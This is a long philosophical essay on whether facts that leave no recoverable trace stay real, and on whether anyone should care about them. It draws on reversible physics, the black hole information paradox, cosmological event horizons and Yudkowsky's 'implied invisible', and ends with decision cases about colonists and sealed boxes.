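Łukasiewicz hoped that a moment of suffering could disappear from reality once all its effects had ended. According to most accounts of the fundamental laws of physics, effects never end completely, because two different states of a closed system (one that exchanges nothing with its surroundings) never evolve into the same state. If the farmer beat the boy, the world today should still differ from how it would have been otherwise, though perhaps in a way that nobody on Earth could ever detect.

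### Why reversible laws never merge two states

In classical mechanics, the complete state of a closed system consists of the position and velocity of every particle. The laws and the present state determine every later state and every earlier one. Suppose two different states, A and B, both led to state C an hour later. Running the equations backwards from C would have to give both A and B, but it gives only one state. A and B must therefore lead to different states.

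A system with only three states shows what reversibility requires. If the rule is that 1 becomes 2, 2 becomes 3 and 3 becomes 1, anyone who finds the system in state 3 knows it was just in state 2. If the rule sends both 1 and 2 to state 3, nobody who finds the system there can tell which state it came from. The second rule erases a fact about the past, which the fundamental laws of classical mechanics don't do.

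Resetting a computer memory leaves it in the same state whether it held a 0 or a 1, but the difference remains in its surroundings. In *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (2003), the IBM physicist Charles Bennett explains that erasing a bit must increase the entropy of the rest of the apparatus or its environment.

Quantum mechanics has a similar rule. It represents states as vectors, and the inner product of two states, written ⟨φ|ψ⟩, measures how much they overlap. The overlap is 1 if the states are identical and 0 if a single measurement could tell them apart with certainty. A closed system that nobody measures evolves by a unitary transformation, which Bennett (2008), in *A Quantum View of the Origin of Randomness, Classicality and Complexity*, defines as one that is linear and preserves inner products. If T is the transformation, then

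⟨Tφ|Tψ⟩ = ⟨φ|ψ⟩

Two states with an overlap of 0 therefore keep an overlap of 0 for as long as the system stays closed.

### One photon leaves

Suppose the last trace of what the farmer did is the state of a single atom, |1⟩ if he beat the boy and |2⟩ if he did not. The atom then drops to its lowest-energy state, |g⟩, and emits a photon. The photon has horizontal polarization, |H⟩, in the first case and vertical polarization, |V⟩, in the second:

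|1⟩ → |g⟩|H⟩

|2⟩ → |g⟩|V⟩

Before the emission, the atom's two possible states had an overlap of 0. Afterwards the atom is in the same state either way, so its overlap is 1, but the photon's two possible states have an overlap of 0. The overlap of the two complete states is the product, 1 × 0 = 0, the same as before.

Someone who can examine only the atom will get each result with the same probability whatever the farmer did. But anyone who catches the photon can send it through a crystal that separates the two polarizations and learn with certainty what the farmer did. If the photon flies off into space, no one left behind can tell the two pasts apart, although the complete states, which include the photon, remain as different as two states can be.

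The atom can lose the difference between its two starting states only if something else takes on exactly as much. If those states had an overlap of 0.6 and the atom still ended in |g⟩ both times, the two photon states would also have to have an overlap of 0.6.

There is a limit to how traceless a replica can be, if traceless means leaving no evidence anywhere. If a thief swaps the vases, the universe is in a different state than if the thief had left them alone, and under unitary evolution the two states never become the same. A replica can therefore be traceless for everyone on Earth, but not for an observer with access to everything. Bennett's *Quantum Information, the Ambiguity of the Past, and the Birth and Death of Complexity* (2009) discusses information about which atom is which. Surrounding matter and light often interact with an atom enough to fix its path, for example from a sugar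 molecule into alcohol during fermentation. Information about the path from the potter's clay to the vase on the shelf is of this kind, and Bennett considers such information especially likely to escape from Earth.

### Facts with many records

Most everyday facts leave far more than one photon's worth of evidence. Quantum Darwinism, a theory developed by the physicist Wojciech Zurek, describes which facts do so.

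Suppose a raindrop can fall in one of two places, L or R, and its quantum state contains both possibilities. Light then scatters off it, and each photon takes a different path depending on where the drop is. After four photons, the combined state is

(|L⟩|llll⟩ + |R⟩|rrrr⟩)/√2

where l and r are the states of photons that scattered off a drop at L or at R. Any one of the photons is now a record of the place. No photon is a record of how the two possibilities were combined, so that information does not spread in the same way. Zurek calls the states that leave such copies pointer states. *Quantum Darwinism* (2009) describes the environment as a witness: people rarely touch the things they observe, and instead intercept a small part of the light that has already touched them. Many people can each intercept a different part and agree about what they saw.

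The number of separate parts of the environment that each contain nearly all the available information about a pointer state is its redundancy. If any thousandth of the scattered light is enough to locate the drop, for instance, the redundancy is about 1,000. *Emergence of the Classical from within the Quantum Universe* (2021) reports that redundancy is huge in models of scattered photons, and that it depends only weakly on how complete each record has to be. (Natural latents have to satisfy a similar condition, but for a chosen set of observables.)

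Light doesn't always leave readable records. In Bennett's example, pots in a kiln are easy to see when lit from outside but disappear in the kiln's own even glow, because radiation at the same temperature as everything around it carries no information about the objects it illuminates. *Redundant Information from Thermal Illumination* (2011) found a milder effect in a model of objects under thermal light. When the light comes from many directions, it records less about the object but destroys the object's quantum superpositions just as effectively. The surroundings can therefore destroy a superposition without leaving evidence that anyone could use.

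*The Objective Past of a Quantum Universe (2013)* extends the theory from states to histories, and counts a history as part of the objective past if there are redundant records of it. This is a good account of why people agree about what happened yesterday, but it does not show that a fact with no accessible records is unreal. Nor does having many records at one time guarantee that any will remain accessible. The firelight that scattered off the farmer's raised hand carried a great many records of it, but most of that light would have reached the walls of the room and turned into heat.

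### How much Earth radiates away

Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight and radiates about the same power into space as heat, roughly like an ideal emitter at 255 kelvin. The entropy of this radiation limits how much information it can carry away.

Thermal radiation at temperature T has an energy density u = aT⁴, where a is a constant. Warming it slightly at a fixed volume adds entropy ds = du/T = 4aT² dT. Adding up these increments from absolute zero gives

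s = (4/3)aT³ = (4/3)u/T

so each joule of radiation carries 4/(3T) of entropy. For Earth this comes to

(4/3) × 1.2 × 10¹⁷ / 255 ≈ 6.3 × 10¹⁴ joules per kelvin each second.

One bit is k ln 2 ≈ 9.57 × 10⁻²⁴ joules per kelvin, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Earth therefore radiates about 6.6 × 10³⁷ bits a second, or 4 × 10³⁰ bits a year from each square metre of its surface. Bennett's own rough estimate is 10³⁰. He compares this with what the planet could store:

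| Information | Bits per square metre per year |
|---|---|
| Heat radiated into space | 10³⁰ |
| What newly formed rock could hold for geological ages | 10²² |
| A video of the whole surface, accurate to a millimetre and a millisecond | 10¹⁶ |
| All the digital data people recorded, as of 2009 | 10⁶ |

Bennett gives the last figure as 10²¹ bits for the whole world, or about two million per square metre. His rock estimate assumes a crust ten kilometres thick that holds one bit per cubic nanometre and lasts 100 million years. Those inputs multiply to 10²³, but even then the outgoing heat has ten million times the capacity of the rock. Almost all of the heat's capacity goes to the random motion of molecules, so the figure does not measure how many interesting facts Earth loses.

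Bennett doubts that new rock automatically records everything in some scrambled form, even though the crust has room for the video. If a known but thoroughly random process scrambles some information, one can learn almost nothing about a minority of the input from a minority of the output. The rock holds only a tiny share of the output of Earth's processes, and most of the rest is already on its way into space. For a similar reason, he doubts that the heat of Earth's deep interior preserves such evidence for half a million years.

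Bennett sorts past facts by where their records are likely to be. The positions of gold rings that Venetians threw into their lagoon over several centuries are still recorded on Earth, although nobody knows them. The lost poems of Sappho and the fate of Jimmy Hoffa, an American union leader who disappeared in 1975, may or may not still be recorded here. Information about where the drops fell in an unrecorded rainstorm, or how the rice grains lay in a recent lunch, has escaped from Earth. The farmer's case probably belongs with Hoffa's, since nobody can be sure that every local trace has gone.

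Catching up with the escaped heat would require travelling faster than light. In slides from 2006, *Quantum State Transformations, Nonlocality, etc*, Bennett wrote that people could not recover escaped information "even in principle". By 2009 he had dropped that phrase and was considering exceptions, such as a distant object that might reflect an old television broadcast back to us. Ordinary heat is much harder to recover. Reconstructing any one fact would require sending back so much heat that Earth would badly overheat.

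### Three senses of "recoverable"

Calling a fact recoverable can mean that the state of the whole universe determines it, that one observer could collect the evidence for it, or that someone could work it out from the evidence in the time available. The table assumes unitary evolution.

| Fact | Does the state of the universe determine it? | Could one observer collect the evidence? | Could that observer work it out? |
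|---|---|---|---|
| The text of a letter burned in a sealed laboratory | Yes | In principle | Not with any known technology |
| The polarization of a photon that has left Earth | Yes | Nobody on Earth could | Yes, with one crystal |
| The state of something that fell into a black hole | Yes | A distant observer could, given enough time | Probably not before the black hole evaporates |

In *Quantum information cannot be completely hidden in correlations*, Braunstein and Pati prove a theorem about where the information goes. They start from the one-time pad, a cipher that combines a message with a random key. A message bit of 1 is encoded as 1 if the key bit is 0, and as 0 if the key bit is 1. Both key bits are equally likely, so the encoded bit is 0 or 1 with probability ½ each, and the same is true for a message bit of 0. Neither the key nor the encoded message alone contains any information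 about the original message, because all of that information is in the correlation between the two.

Braunstein and Pati proved that an arbitrary quantum state cannot disappear between two systems in this way. Suppose a process takes any state |ψ⟩ and leaves the output system in a condition that does not depend on |ψ⟩. Because the process is linear and preserves inner products, its result must have the form

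|ψ⟩ → Σ √pₖ |k⟩ ⊗ |qₖ⟩|ψ⟩

where |k⟩ describes the output system and everything after the ⊗ describes the rest of the world. The numbers pₖ do not depend on |ψ⟩, and the rest of the world contains |ψ⟩ intact. Someone who controlled all of it could recover the state without touching the output system. The result is known as the no-hiding theorem, and it still holds approximately when the process hides the state imperfectly. *Demonstration of the No-Hiding Theorem on the 5 Qubit IBM Quantum Computer* (2017) reports a small-scale test.

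The theorem guarantees that the missing state is somewhere in the environment, but collecting it all may be impossible. Some of the radiation that leaves Earth will pass beyond the cosmological event horizon. Bennett thinks the accelerating expansion of the universe probably prevents even a very fast ship from overtaking this radiation, although light travels slightly slower in the thin gas between the stars than in a perfect vacuum.

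An observer who did collect everything might still be unable to decode it. Harlow and Hayden (2013), in *Quantum Computation vs. Firewalls*, studied an observer who gathers the radiation from an old black hole and tries to extract information from it before jumping in. If the radiation contains n quantum bits (qubits), the black hole evaporates in a time proportional to n^(3/2). But a general unitary transformation of n qubits takes around 2^(2n) elementary operations, because there are far more transformations than short sequences of operations. Using what is known about the black hole's state lowers the estimate to 2^(n+r), where r is the number of qubits still in the hole. For n = 100 and r = 50, that is about 10^45 operations, while n^(3/2) is 1,000.

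Harlow and Hayden conjecture that there is no shortcut for decoding a black hole's radiation, but they cannot prove it. For a black hole as heavy as the sun, Scott Aaronson's lecture notes *The Complexity of Quantum States and Transformations* (2016) put the evaporation time at about 10⁶⁷ years and the decoding time, in Harlow and Hayden's idealized model, at about 2 to the power of 10⁶⁷ years. Brakerski's *Black-Hole Radiation Decoding is Quantum Cryptography* (2022) strengthened the case by proving that decoding is hard if and only if certain kinds of quantum cryptography are possible, so a shortcut would rule out those kinds of cryptography.

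Their limit applies to the person who jumps into the black hole. They say an observer far from it has all the time and memory needed to examine the radiation, apart from possible limits due to cosmology.

### Black holes

The table's last row is based on the assumption that black holes follow the same rules as everything else, which Stephen Hawking denied. He had calculated that a black hole slowly radiates away its mass, and that the radiation doesn't depend on the details of what fell in. In his 1976 paper "Breakdown of Predictability in Gravitational Collapse", he concluded that information about those details is destroyed. By his reasoning, if the vase and its replica had the same mass, charge and rotation, and someone threw one into a black hole, nothing left after the hole evaporated would reveal which one it had been.

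Some physicists hoped the missing information was in correlations between the radiation and the inside of the black hole, like the message in a one-time pad. The no-hiding theorem rules this out for arbitrary quantum states. Braunstein and Pati conclude that either evolution is not unitary or Hawking's calculation fails, even for very large black holes.

Don Page worked out what the radiation should look like if evolution is unitary. He treated the black hole and its radiation as two parts of one system in a random pure state, which has zero total entropy. The entropy of the radiation then depends on the size of the smaller part. For a toy black hole that starts with 100 qubits and emits them one by one, the approximate entropies are:

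| Qubits emitted | Entropy of the radiation on Hawking's account | Entropy if evolution is unitary |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 bits | 25 bits |
| 50 | 50 bits | 50 bits |
| 75 | 75 bits | 25 bits |
| 100 | 100 bits | 0 bits |

The rise and fall in the last column is the Page curve. The two accounts agree until about halfway, so an observer could not tell which is right from the early radiation alone.

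In 2019, physicists derived the Page curve from calculations about gravity. *Quantum entanglement in cosmology* (2025) explains that the method allows the entropy of the radiation to include contributions from regions inside the black hole, called islands. Each outgoing particle is entangled with a partner inside, so counting the partners together with the radiation cancels much of the entropy that Hawking found. An island also adds a term proportional to the area of its boundary. The entropy is the lowest total given by either no island or an island for which small changes in position leave the total unchanged. Early on, having no island gives the lowest total, and the entropy rises. Later, an island gives a lower total, and the entropy falls as the hole shrinks.

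Physicists disagree about how much this settles. *Page curves and island's delays in asymptotically flat 2d spacetimes with injections* (2025) says such calculations resolve the paradox, while *Entanglement Islands, Page curves and Phase Transitions of Kerr-AdS Black Holes* (2026) calls this only a possible resolution and notes that few results cover rotating black holes. The first island calculations connected the black hole to an outside reservoir without gravity, which in effect gave mass to the graviton, the hypothetical particle of gravity. Some critics claim that islands, and even the Page curve, depend on that mass. *An apologia for islands* (2025) responds with examples that have massless gravitons and no reservoir. It also argues that careful experiments on many copies of a black hole could measure the Page curve, though nobody is close to doing such an experiment.

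*Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 1,675 people who answered an open online questionnaire from *Physics Magazine* in 2025. Of the respondents, 30.5% thought the radiation preserves the information, 23.7% thought a remnant of the black hole does, and 18.8% thought the information is irretrievably lost. The respondents were self-selected and many were not specialists, but an earlier poll of 85 scientists at a black hole conference, the *Copenhagen Survey on Black Holes and Fundamental Physics* (2025), also found that only 53% believed the information is preserved. The island calculations are good evidence for unitarity in the models they cover, but they have not produced a consensus.

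### Collapse and the missing photon

Measurement raises a similar problem. In the Copenhagen interpretation, as the survey describes it, measuring a quantum state collapses it to a single outcome. Different states can collapse to the same outcome, so if collapse is a real physical process, it can erase the fact of which state came before.

Suppose the photon from the farmer's island reaches a detector that distinguishes two diagonal polarizations, |D⟩ and |A⟩, instead of horizontal (|H⟩) and vertical (|V⟩). |H⟩ is (|D⟩ + |A⟩)/√2 and |V⟩ is (|D⟩ − |A⟩)/√2, so each result has probability ½ whatever the farmer did. If the state collapses to |D⟩, the photon and the detector end up in exactly the same condition in both cases, and no trace of the difference remains anywhere in the universe.

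If there is no collapse, the detector's states |d⟩ and |a⟩ become entangled with the photon's:

|H⟩ → (|D⟩|d⟩ + |A⟩|a⟩)/√2

|V⟩ → (|D⟩|d⟩ − |A⟩|a⟩)/√2

The overlap of these two results is ½ − ½ = 0, so the difference survives in the sign. Nobody could find it by examining only the photon or only the detector. The no-hiding theorem allows a single yes-or-no fact to survive only in a correlation, because the theorem concerns processes that hide every possible state, including superpositions of |H⟩ and |V⟩.

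In the *Physics Magazine* survey, 35.7% of respondents chose the Copenhagen interpretation and 6.5% chose theories in which a physical process causes collapse. Another 11% chose the many-worlds interpretation, in which collapse never happens and every outcome occurs in some branch of the world.

Unitary evolution raises a different problem for the idea that there is one true past. In the raindrop example, the state of the universe contains both outcomes, each in its own branch. While Earth still has records of the drop, the people in each branch agree on one place. Once the last record leaves, everything on Earth is the same in both branches. Bennett concludes that people then "have little justification for continuing to think that one alternative actually happened". He compares the drop's position to the path of a photon through an interferometer, which sends light along two routes at once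 and recombines it without recording which one it took.

The escape of the records may change less than this suggests. On the same account, both outcomes had already occurred when people were standing around the crater. When the last photon left, those people lost their connection to one of the outcomes, but the other outcome became no more real than before. Bennett also acknowledges a rival view, in which an irreversible measurement takes place somewhere in the sky, so the drop fell in one definite place and people have merely forgotten where. He prefers his own view but calls the choice a matter of taste.

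### What reversibility can do for a lost fact

Unitarity does solve one of the problems with writing a utility function on a summary. Let T be the rule that turns the state of the universe in 1650 into its state today. T never merges two states, so it has an inverse, and any utility function U on the states of 1650 can carry over to a function V on today's states:

V(today's state) = U(T⁻¹(today's state))

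The farmer's two possible pasts therefore keep their values of −100 and 0, and burning the last letter changes neither.

This helps presentists who need something in the present to make statements about the past true. In a deterministic, reversible universe with a single history, every past fact would be settled by Markosian's test, however widely its traces had scattered. If the universe has many branches, its present state determines the complete quantum state in 1650 but doesn't pick out one branch as the only real one. Dummett's anti-realist gains much less, because anti-realism requires evidence that someone could use, and any heat that left the island in 1650 is now more than 370 light-years away.

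Nor does it give the descendant any way to find out what happened. The two states of the universe look the same from Earth, so a descendant who put the chance of the beating at 0.3 should leave it there. Calculating V exactly would require the complete state of the universe, which nobody could collect, and a computation nobody could finish. Calculating an expected value requires neither, but it does require a model that keeps the two pasts separate.

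There may not even be a single state of the universe for V to apply to. Harlow and Hayden describe a proposal called strong complementarity, in which each observer has a separate quantum theory and the theories must agree only on experiments whose results the observers could share. If that is right for horizons in general, unitarity within one observer's theory guarantees nothing about regions that the observer can never reach.

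Someone who hopes the boy was not beaten cares about the boy, and would care very little about the pattern in distant radiation. If black holes or collapse destroyed that pattern tomorrow, a realist about the past would still say the farmer either beat him or did not.

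## Regions and people beyond the cosmological horizon

Nobody alive today can help the boy on the island. But how the colonists bound for a distant supercluster fare depends on what people on Earth do before the launch, even though nobody on Earth will ever find out. Whether any places exist that we can affect but never hear back from depends on how the universe expands.

### How far we can see and how far we can reach

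Galaxies outside our small group are moving away from us because the space between us is expanding. Cosmologists often factor out this expansion by using comoving distance, which is the distance between two galaxies today. Two galaxies that move apart only because space expands keep the same comoving distance. All distances below are comoving.

The particle horizon is the greatest distance from which light could have reached us since the Big Bang. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts it at 46.4 billion light-years, and the region inside it is the observable universe. The event horizon is the greatest distance that light leaving Earth now could ever reach. Ord puts it at 16.5 billion light-years and calls the region inside it the affectable universe. The light never stops, but the expansion of space makes each further light-year of comoving distance take longer to cross, so the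 total approaches a limit. By symmetry, an event happening today will eventually be visible from Earth only if it is inside the event horizon.

Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so the affectable universe contains about (16.5/46.4)³ ≈ 4.5% of the galaxies in the observable universe, or some 20 billion. About three of these galaxies become unreachable every year.

*The Expanding Universe* (Davis, 2026) places the event horizon at a redshift of about 1.8, meaning that light from a galaxy there reaches us stretched to 2.8 times its original wavelength. Most of the galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field, an image of very distant galaxies, are already beyond it. We see them as they were billions of years ago, and the light they emit now will never reach us.

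The colonists' outward journey and their reply can together cover at most 16.5 billion light-years. If they travel at almost the speed of light to a galaxy D billion light-years away, light that leaves when they arrive can cover only another 16.5 − D billion light-years. Their reply has to cover D billion light-years, so it reaches Earth only if D is less than half of 16.5, or about 8.2.

Suppose the supercluster is 12 billion light-years away. When the ship arrives, light can travel only another 4.5 billion light-years, so a message home would never get there. But light that leaves Earth at any time in roughly the next five billion years will reach the supercluster, so people on Earth could keep sending news to colonists who can never answer.

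| Distance today, in billions of light-years | Can anything we send now arrive? | What can people who stay on Earth ever see there? |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 8.2 | Yes | The effects of what we send |
| 8.2 to 16.5 | Yes | Today's events, but no effects of what we send |
| 16.5 to 46.4 | No | Only events from before today |
| 46.4 to 62.9 | No | Nothing yet, but some early history later |
| 62.9 to 79.4 | No | Nothing, though a traveller could see some early history |
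| Beyond 79.4 | No | Nothing, and no traveller could see anything either |

Light emitted at the Big Bang can never cover more than 62.9 billion light-years, so no one on Earth will ever see farther than that. Someone who first travelled almost 16.5 billion light-years from Earth could see that much farther in the same direction.

Whether the senders can travel also affects which distinctions count as undetectable, because the predictive quotient allows for every action they could take, including following the ship to look. From here on, the senders have no second ship and must stay on Earth.

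### A horizon that depends on the future

Let a(t) be the size of cosmic distances at time t compared with today. The comoving distance that light can cover from now on is

∫ c dt / a(t)

taken from the present to the end of time. If a(t) eventually grows like tⁿ, the integral is finite when n is greater than 1 and infinite otherwise. In a universe that expands forever, an event horizon therefore exists if the expansion keeps accelerating in this way.

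Cosmologists call whatever causes the acceleration dark energy, and describe it by w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. In the standard model w is always −1, and the expansion becomes exponential. For a constant w above −1, once dark energy dominates, n = 2/(3(1 + w)), which is greater than 1 as long as w is below −1/3. Ord's condition for an event horizon, that w stay below −1/3, is therefore the right one here. Davis says that the expansion must be at least exponential in the long run, which is too strict. If w is −0.8, then n is 10/3, so the expansion is slower than exponential, but the integral is still finite.

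Recent measurements suggest that w may be changing. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) maps galaxies to reconstruct how the universe has expanded. *Does DESI Provide Evidence for Dynamical Dark Energy?* (2026) reports that DESI's second data release, combined with the oldest light in the universe, favours changing dark energy at about 3.1 sigma, below the 5 sigma physicists usually require before they claim a discovery.

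Adding data from exploding stars raises the figure to as much as 4.2 sigma, but the result depends heavily on which stars astronomers include and how they calibrate the data, according to *Dark Energy in the DESI Era* (2026). *Study of dynamical dark energy* (Wang, Wang and Zhang, 2026) found between 2.1 and 3.7 sigma after the Dark Energy Survey, a separate project in Chile, recalibrated its exploding-star data. The survey's own analysis of its full data, *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (2026), found 3.0 sigma when it included data from DESI and the oldest light.

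That analysis also shows how much is at stake for the colonists. It uses the formula

w(a) = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a)

and, without the oldest light, finds best values of w₀ = −0.84 and wₐ = −0.53. When the universe has doubled in size, a is 2 and the formula gives w = −0.31, which is just above −1/3. If the formula held from then on, the acceleration would end, there would be no event horizon, and the colonists could eventually write home.

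This is a long way to extend a formula fitted to the past, especially when wₐ is uncertain by about ±0.3. *Does DESI Provide Evidence for Dynamical Dark Energy?* also argues that measurements of the expansion can show a departure from the standard model but not its cause. Without knowing the cause, nobody can confidently predict how the expansion will continue. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, mentions a remote possibility that the expansion will reverse and the universe will collapse.

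Better measurements will not settle the matter completely. In *Causal structures in inflation*, Ellis and Uzan (2014) point out that nobody can establish an event horizon in a finite time, because it depends on an observer's entire future. They illustrate this with an observer who accelerates through ordinary space that isn't expanding. Suppose an astronaut leaves home with a constant acceleration equal to Earth's gravity. If she accelerates forever, no signal sent from home more than about 0.97 years after her departure will ever reach her. But if she ever turns off the engine, even in the distant future, every signal will eventually catch up with her.

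This matters because the predictive quotient treats two situations as distinct if even one late observation could tell them apart, as with the museum's sealed letter. If the senders think there is a 1% chance that dark energy will fade enough for the colonists to write home, a thriving colony and a dead one give different probabilities for what Earth will one day receive. The quotient merges the two only for senders who are certain that no message can arrive, or that they won't be there to read it. The rest of this section assumes that the senders are certain no message can arrive.

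### The photon that flies away

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in the Implied Invisible* asks whether things continue to exist once we can never interact with them again. In its example, someone sends a photon into the void between superclusters. The photon will hit nothing, nobody can overtake it, and the accelerating expansion of the universe will eventually put it beyond any possible interaction with the sender. The question is whether the sender should believe that the photon then disappears.

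Yudkowsky says no, because this would violate the conservation of energy and nearly every other law of physics. (Davis explains that an expanding universe has no well-defined total energy to conserve. But energy conservation still holds at every point in space, and a vanishing photon would violate that.)

Yudkowsky uses Solomonoff induction to answer the possible objection that nobody needs to assume something undetectable exists. This formal version of Occam's razor judges a hypothesis by the length of the computer program needed to simulate it, and each additional bit halves the hypothesis's initial probability. A program that contains the laws of physics already makes the photon keep going. A programmer would have to add a rule to make it vanish when the sender loses contact, so the hypothesis that it vanishes is more complicated.

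Yudkowsky concludes that we should distinguish the *implied* invisible from the *additional* invisible. The sender believes the photon still exists because its continued flight follows from laws that experiments have tested many times, so its survival is as probable as those laws. But if the sender believed, for no reason, that the photon had hit a speck of dust on the way, that would be a belief in the additional invisible. Yudkowsky says such beliefs should keep the probability they had before anyone looked for evidence.

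He uses the colony ship to show why this matters. The laws that describe the ship at launch also imply that it still exists after it loses contact. If an inspector finds before the launch that a life-support seal will fail after a certain number of years, the colonists' deaths are an implied invisible too. A sender who worried that a passing monster would eat the ship would be adding an event that the laws don't imply.

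In the comments on *Belief in the Implied Invisible*, one reader asked what there was to argue about, since someone who thinks the universe stops where contact does expects exactly the same experiences as everyone else. But that person might make different choices before a colony ship launches. If they think the ship will stop existing once it is out of contact, they have no reason to pay for what the colonists will need after that.

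Another reader argued that existence is a relation between things, so the photon stops existing relative to the sender. Even if that is right, the colonists still exist relative to one another, and the senders can hope that their lives go well. A third asked whether someone on board should worry that Earth will stop existing during the journey. If losing contact destroyed things, it would have to destroy both sides.

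### The size of the world and the observer's place in it

Yudkowsky's argument relies on a measure of simplicity that counts the length of a program but not how much memory it uses. A simulation of a billion galaxies needs far more memory than a simulation of one, but hardly any more code. Someone who thinks larger worlds are less simple could reject this measure.

A penalty in proportion to memory would have badly misled astronomers, because it would have counted against larger universes, and the universe has repeatedly turned out to be larger than people thought. Yudkowsky recalls reading that people once used Occam's razor to argue against the idea that the Milky Way was made of billions of stars, but he could not find the source.

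One reader suggested a much gentler penalty, which would make no difference to most judgements but might decide close ones. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) cites an estimate, with 99% confidence, that the whole universe is at least 7.7 times as large as the observable part. If each doubling of memory added one bit to the penalty, a universe 7.7 times as large would be penalised by log₂ 7.7 ≈ 2.9 bits more than one that stopped at the edge of what we can see. A rule that deleted everything outside a sphere centred on Earth would almost certainly take more than three bits to write. Deleting a single ship would save a negligible amount of memory.

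Another reader noticed that a simulation of the whole universe does not predict what a particular person will see unless the program also includes that person's address. A larger universe requires a longer address. Picking out one of 20 billion galaxies, for example, takes about 34 bits. Someone replied that the address needs only enough detail to predict the next observation, so it need not specify the observer's exact position.

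The program length needed to specify Earth's location also doesn't support the idea that the ship vanishes. A program with an extra rule that removes the ship once its signals can no longer reach Earth must specify that location too.

Yudkowsky concedes that if a model's predictions depend on exactly where every particle started, those positions count towards its length. This makes models of detailed worlds longer, but deleting the ship after simulating its launch still doesn't make a model shorter.

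### Places we can neither affect nor observe

The argument is less secure for a galaxy 100 billion light-years away than for the colonists. People launched the colonists, but no information about the galaxy has ever reached us. *Special theory of regularity* (2022) holds that the laws we know are laws of the observable universe only, and that any claim about what lies beyond is fiction or philosophical speculation. Even this view allows claims about the colonists, because a supercluster 12 billion light-years away is well inside the observable universe. We can see its past, and we have as much reason to apply our laws there as in any other galaxy we can see.

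The view also has trouble with galaxies just out of sight. Ord estimates that about 25 more come into view each year, at least as the gas that will form them. It would be odd if the laws of nature began to apply to them only when their light reached us. *Numerical coincidences and 'tuning' in cosmology* argues that waiting billions of years for an observation differs only in degree from waiting a few decades for a better telescope.

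*Concluding Perspective* extends the argument by asking why a galaxy that will never be visible should be any less real than one that will appear in a trillion years. It acknowledges that some may call this a slippery slope. Never becoming visible does differ from becoming visible very late, but the colony ship also passes permanently beyond observation, and it would be strange to say that this makes the people on board less real.

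The larger difficulty is knowing what the distant galaxies are like. Ellis and Uzan note that estimates of the size of the whole universe assume that the pattern we see continues far beyond what we can observe, and that space does not wrap around on itself in an unexpected way. Nobody can test either assumption, and the first is false in some theories of the early universe. Belief in inhabitants 100 billion light-years away is therefore a much less secure extrapolation than belief in the colonists.

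The two cases also differ in whether anyone can help. A person may hope that strangers 100 billion light-years away are happy, but nothing done on Earth can help them. The senders can provide the working life support that the colonists need.

### Two launches that look the same

Suppose the senders can choose between two ships. Both will carry the same people, send the same cheerful messages and fall silent at the same time. The first has life support that will last. The second is cheaper, but its life support will fail shortly after it sends the last message that can ever reach Earth. The senders know all this from the engineers' report.

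| | Sound ship | Cheap ship |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 10 | 7 |
| Value to the senders of the messages they receive | 20 | 20 |
| Value of what happens to the colonists afterwards | 500 | −200 |
| Total without the colonists' fate | 10 | 13 |
| Total with the colonists' fate | 510 | −187 |

A utility function that counts only the price and the messages scores the cheap ship higher, 13 to 10. The senders who use it are not mistaken about anything and can predict the deaths as accurately as anyone else, but the function does not include the deaths in the total.

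The choice of ship leaves evidence on Earth. While the invoice survives, anyone who looks it up will see a price that depends on which ship was bought, so the predictive quotient puts the two launches in different classes. Someone could then attach the colonists' fate to the class in which the invoice shows the higher price. This stops working once the invoice, the report and everyone's memories are gone, because the two launches then fall into one class. Senders who judged a launch by the class it would eventually end up in would again save the 3 and buy the cheap ship.

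Giving the merged class an average value would not help, because both ships would receive the same value and the senders would still prefer the cheaper one. To prefer the sound ship, the senders need a model in which life support affects the colonists even when it has no further effect on Earth.

### A sealed box and a black hole

Another reader of Yudkowsky's essay described a case that does not depend on distance or cosmology. Someone locks a person in a black box that will torture its occupant for 50 years and then destroy all the evidence. The reader could not observe what was happening inside, just as they could not catch the escaping photon, but still considered it very bad.

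We can turn this into a choice by adding a second box, in which the occupant sleeps comfortably for 50 years. The boxes look and sound the same, and both destroy their contents at the end. An operator whose utility function depends only on their own observations would start the first box instead of the second for a dollar. This seems even worse than buying the cheap ship, perhaps because the victim is in the next room.

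As with the daughter who broke off contact, the difference is undetectable only from outside, because the person in the box knows which box it is.

A black hole can separate two people in a similar way. According to general relativity, a traveller who falls into a very large one notices nothing special as she crosses its horizon. If its mass is ten billion times that of the sun, she could then take up to about 43 hours to reach the centre, though tidal forces would kill her somewhat before that. She can still see light from outside, but no signal she sends can get out.

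Suppose her brother packs her bag and can include either a real painkiller or a dummy pill, which she will take only after crossing the horizon. She will find out which it was, but he never will unless he can somehow decode the black hole's radiation. A utility function over her observations gives her a reason to want the real painkiller, but one over his observations gives him no reason to pack it unless he also counts what she will feel.

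### Colonists or beliefs about colonists

A critic might accept all these choices but suggest that the senders may care only about their own state of mind, since they will never observe the consequences. On this view, they buy the sound ship because they like believing that the colonists will be well, and they can observe that belief on Earth.

There is some truth in this. People do feel better when they think that those they care about are safe, and any decision has to use the beliefs the person has when making it. If p is the probability that the colonists will thrive, the expected value of their fate is

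p × 500 + (1 − p) × (−200)

In this formula, the belief is a weight. The values 500 and −200 are assigned to what happens to the colonists, not to having the belief.

We can separate the two explanations with a pill, as we did for the collector's vase. Suppose the cheap ship comes with a free pill that will convince the sender it is sound. If she only wants to believe the ship is sound, she should take the pill and save the money, but if she wants the colonists to live, she should refuse.

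The critic could reply that the sender refuses only because she dislikes being deceived. To test this, suppose she can have the sound ship only by taking a different pill that will convince her for the rest of her life that the colonists died. She would be deceived and miserable, but they would live. If she accepts, she gives up true beliefs as well as pleasant ones for their sake.

The critic might reply that only her belief at the moment she decides matters. Before she swallows the second pill, she believes that the colonists will live, and this pleases her enough to explain her choice. But this explanation now fits whatever she does. On this account, she ranks her options by what she currently expects to happen to the colonists, as would someone who cared about them.

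The argument that concern for the colonists is really concern for a present belief would apply equally to a person's plans for her own life. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay observed that nobody can interact with their future self either. Hungry people arrange for a later person to be fed, and compassionate people arrange for another person to feel better. If the argument is right, someone making dinner is also really concerned with a present belief. The critic may answer that the cook will be there to taste the food. The cases do differ in that way, but a critic who gives this answer concedes that the cook wants a meal that will exist later, not just a present belief.

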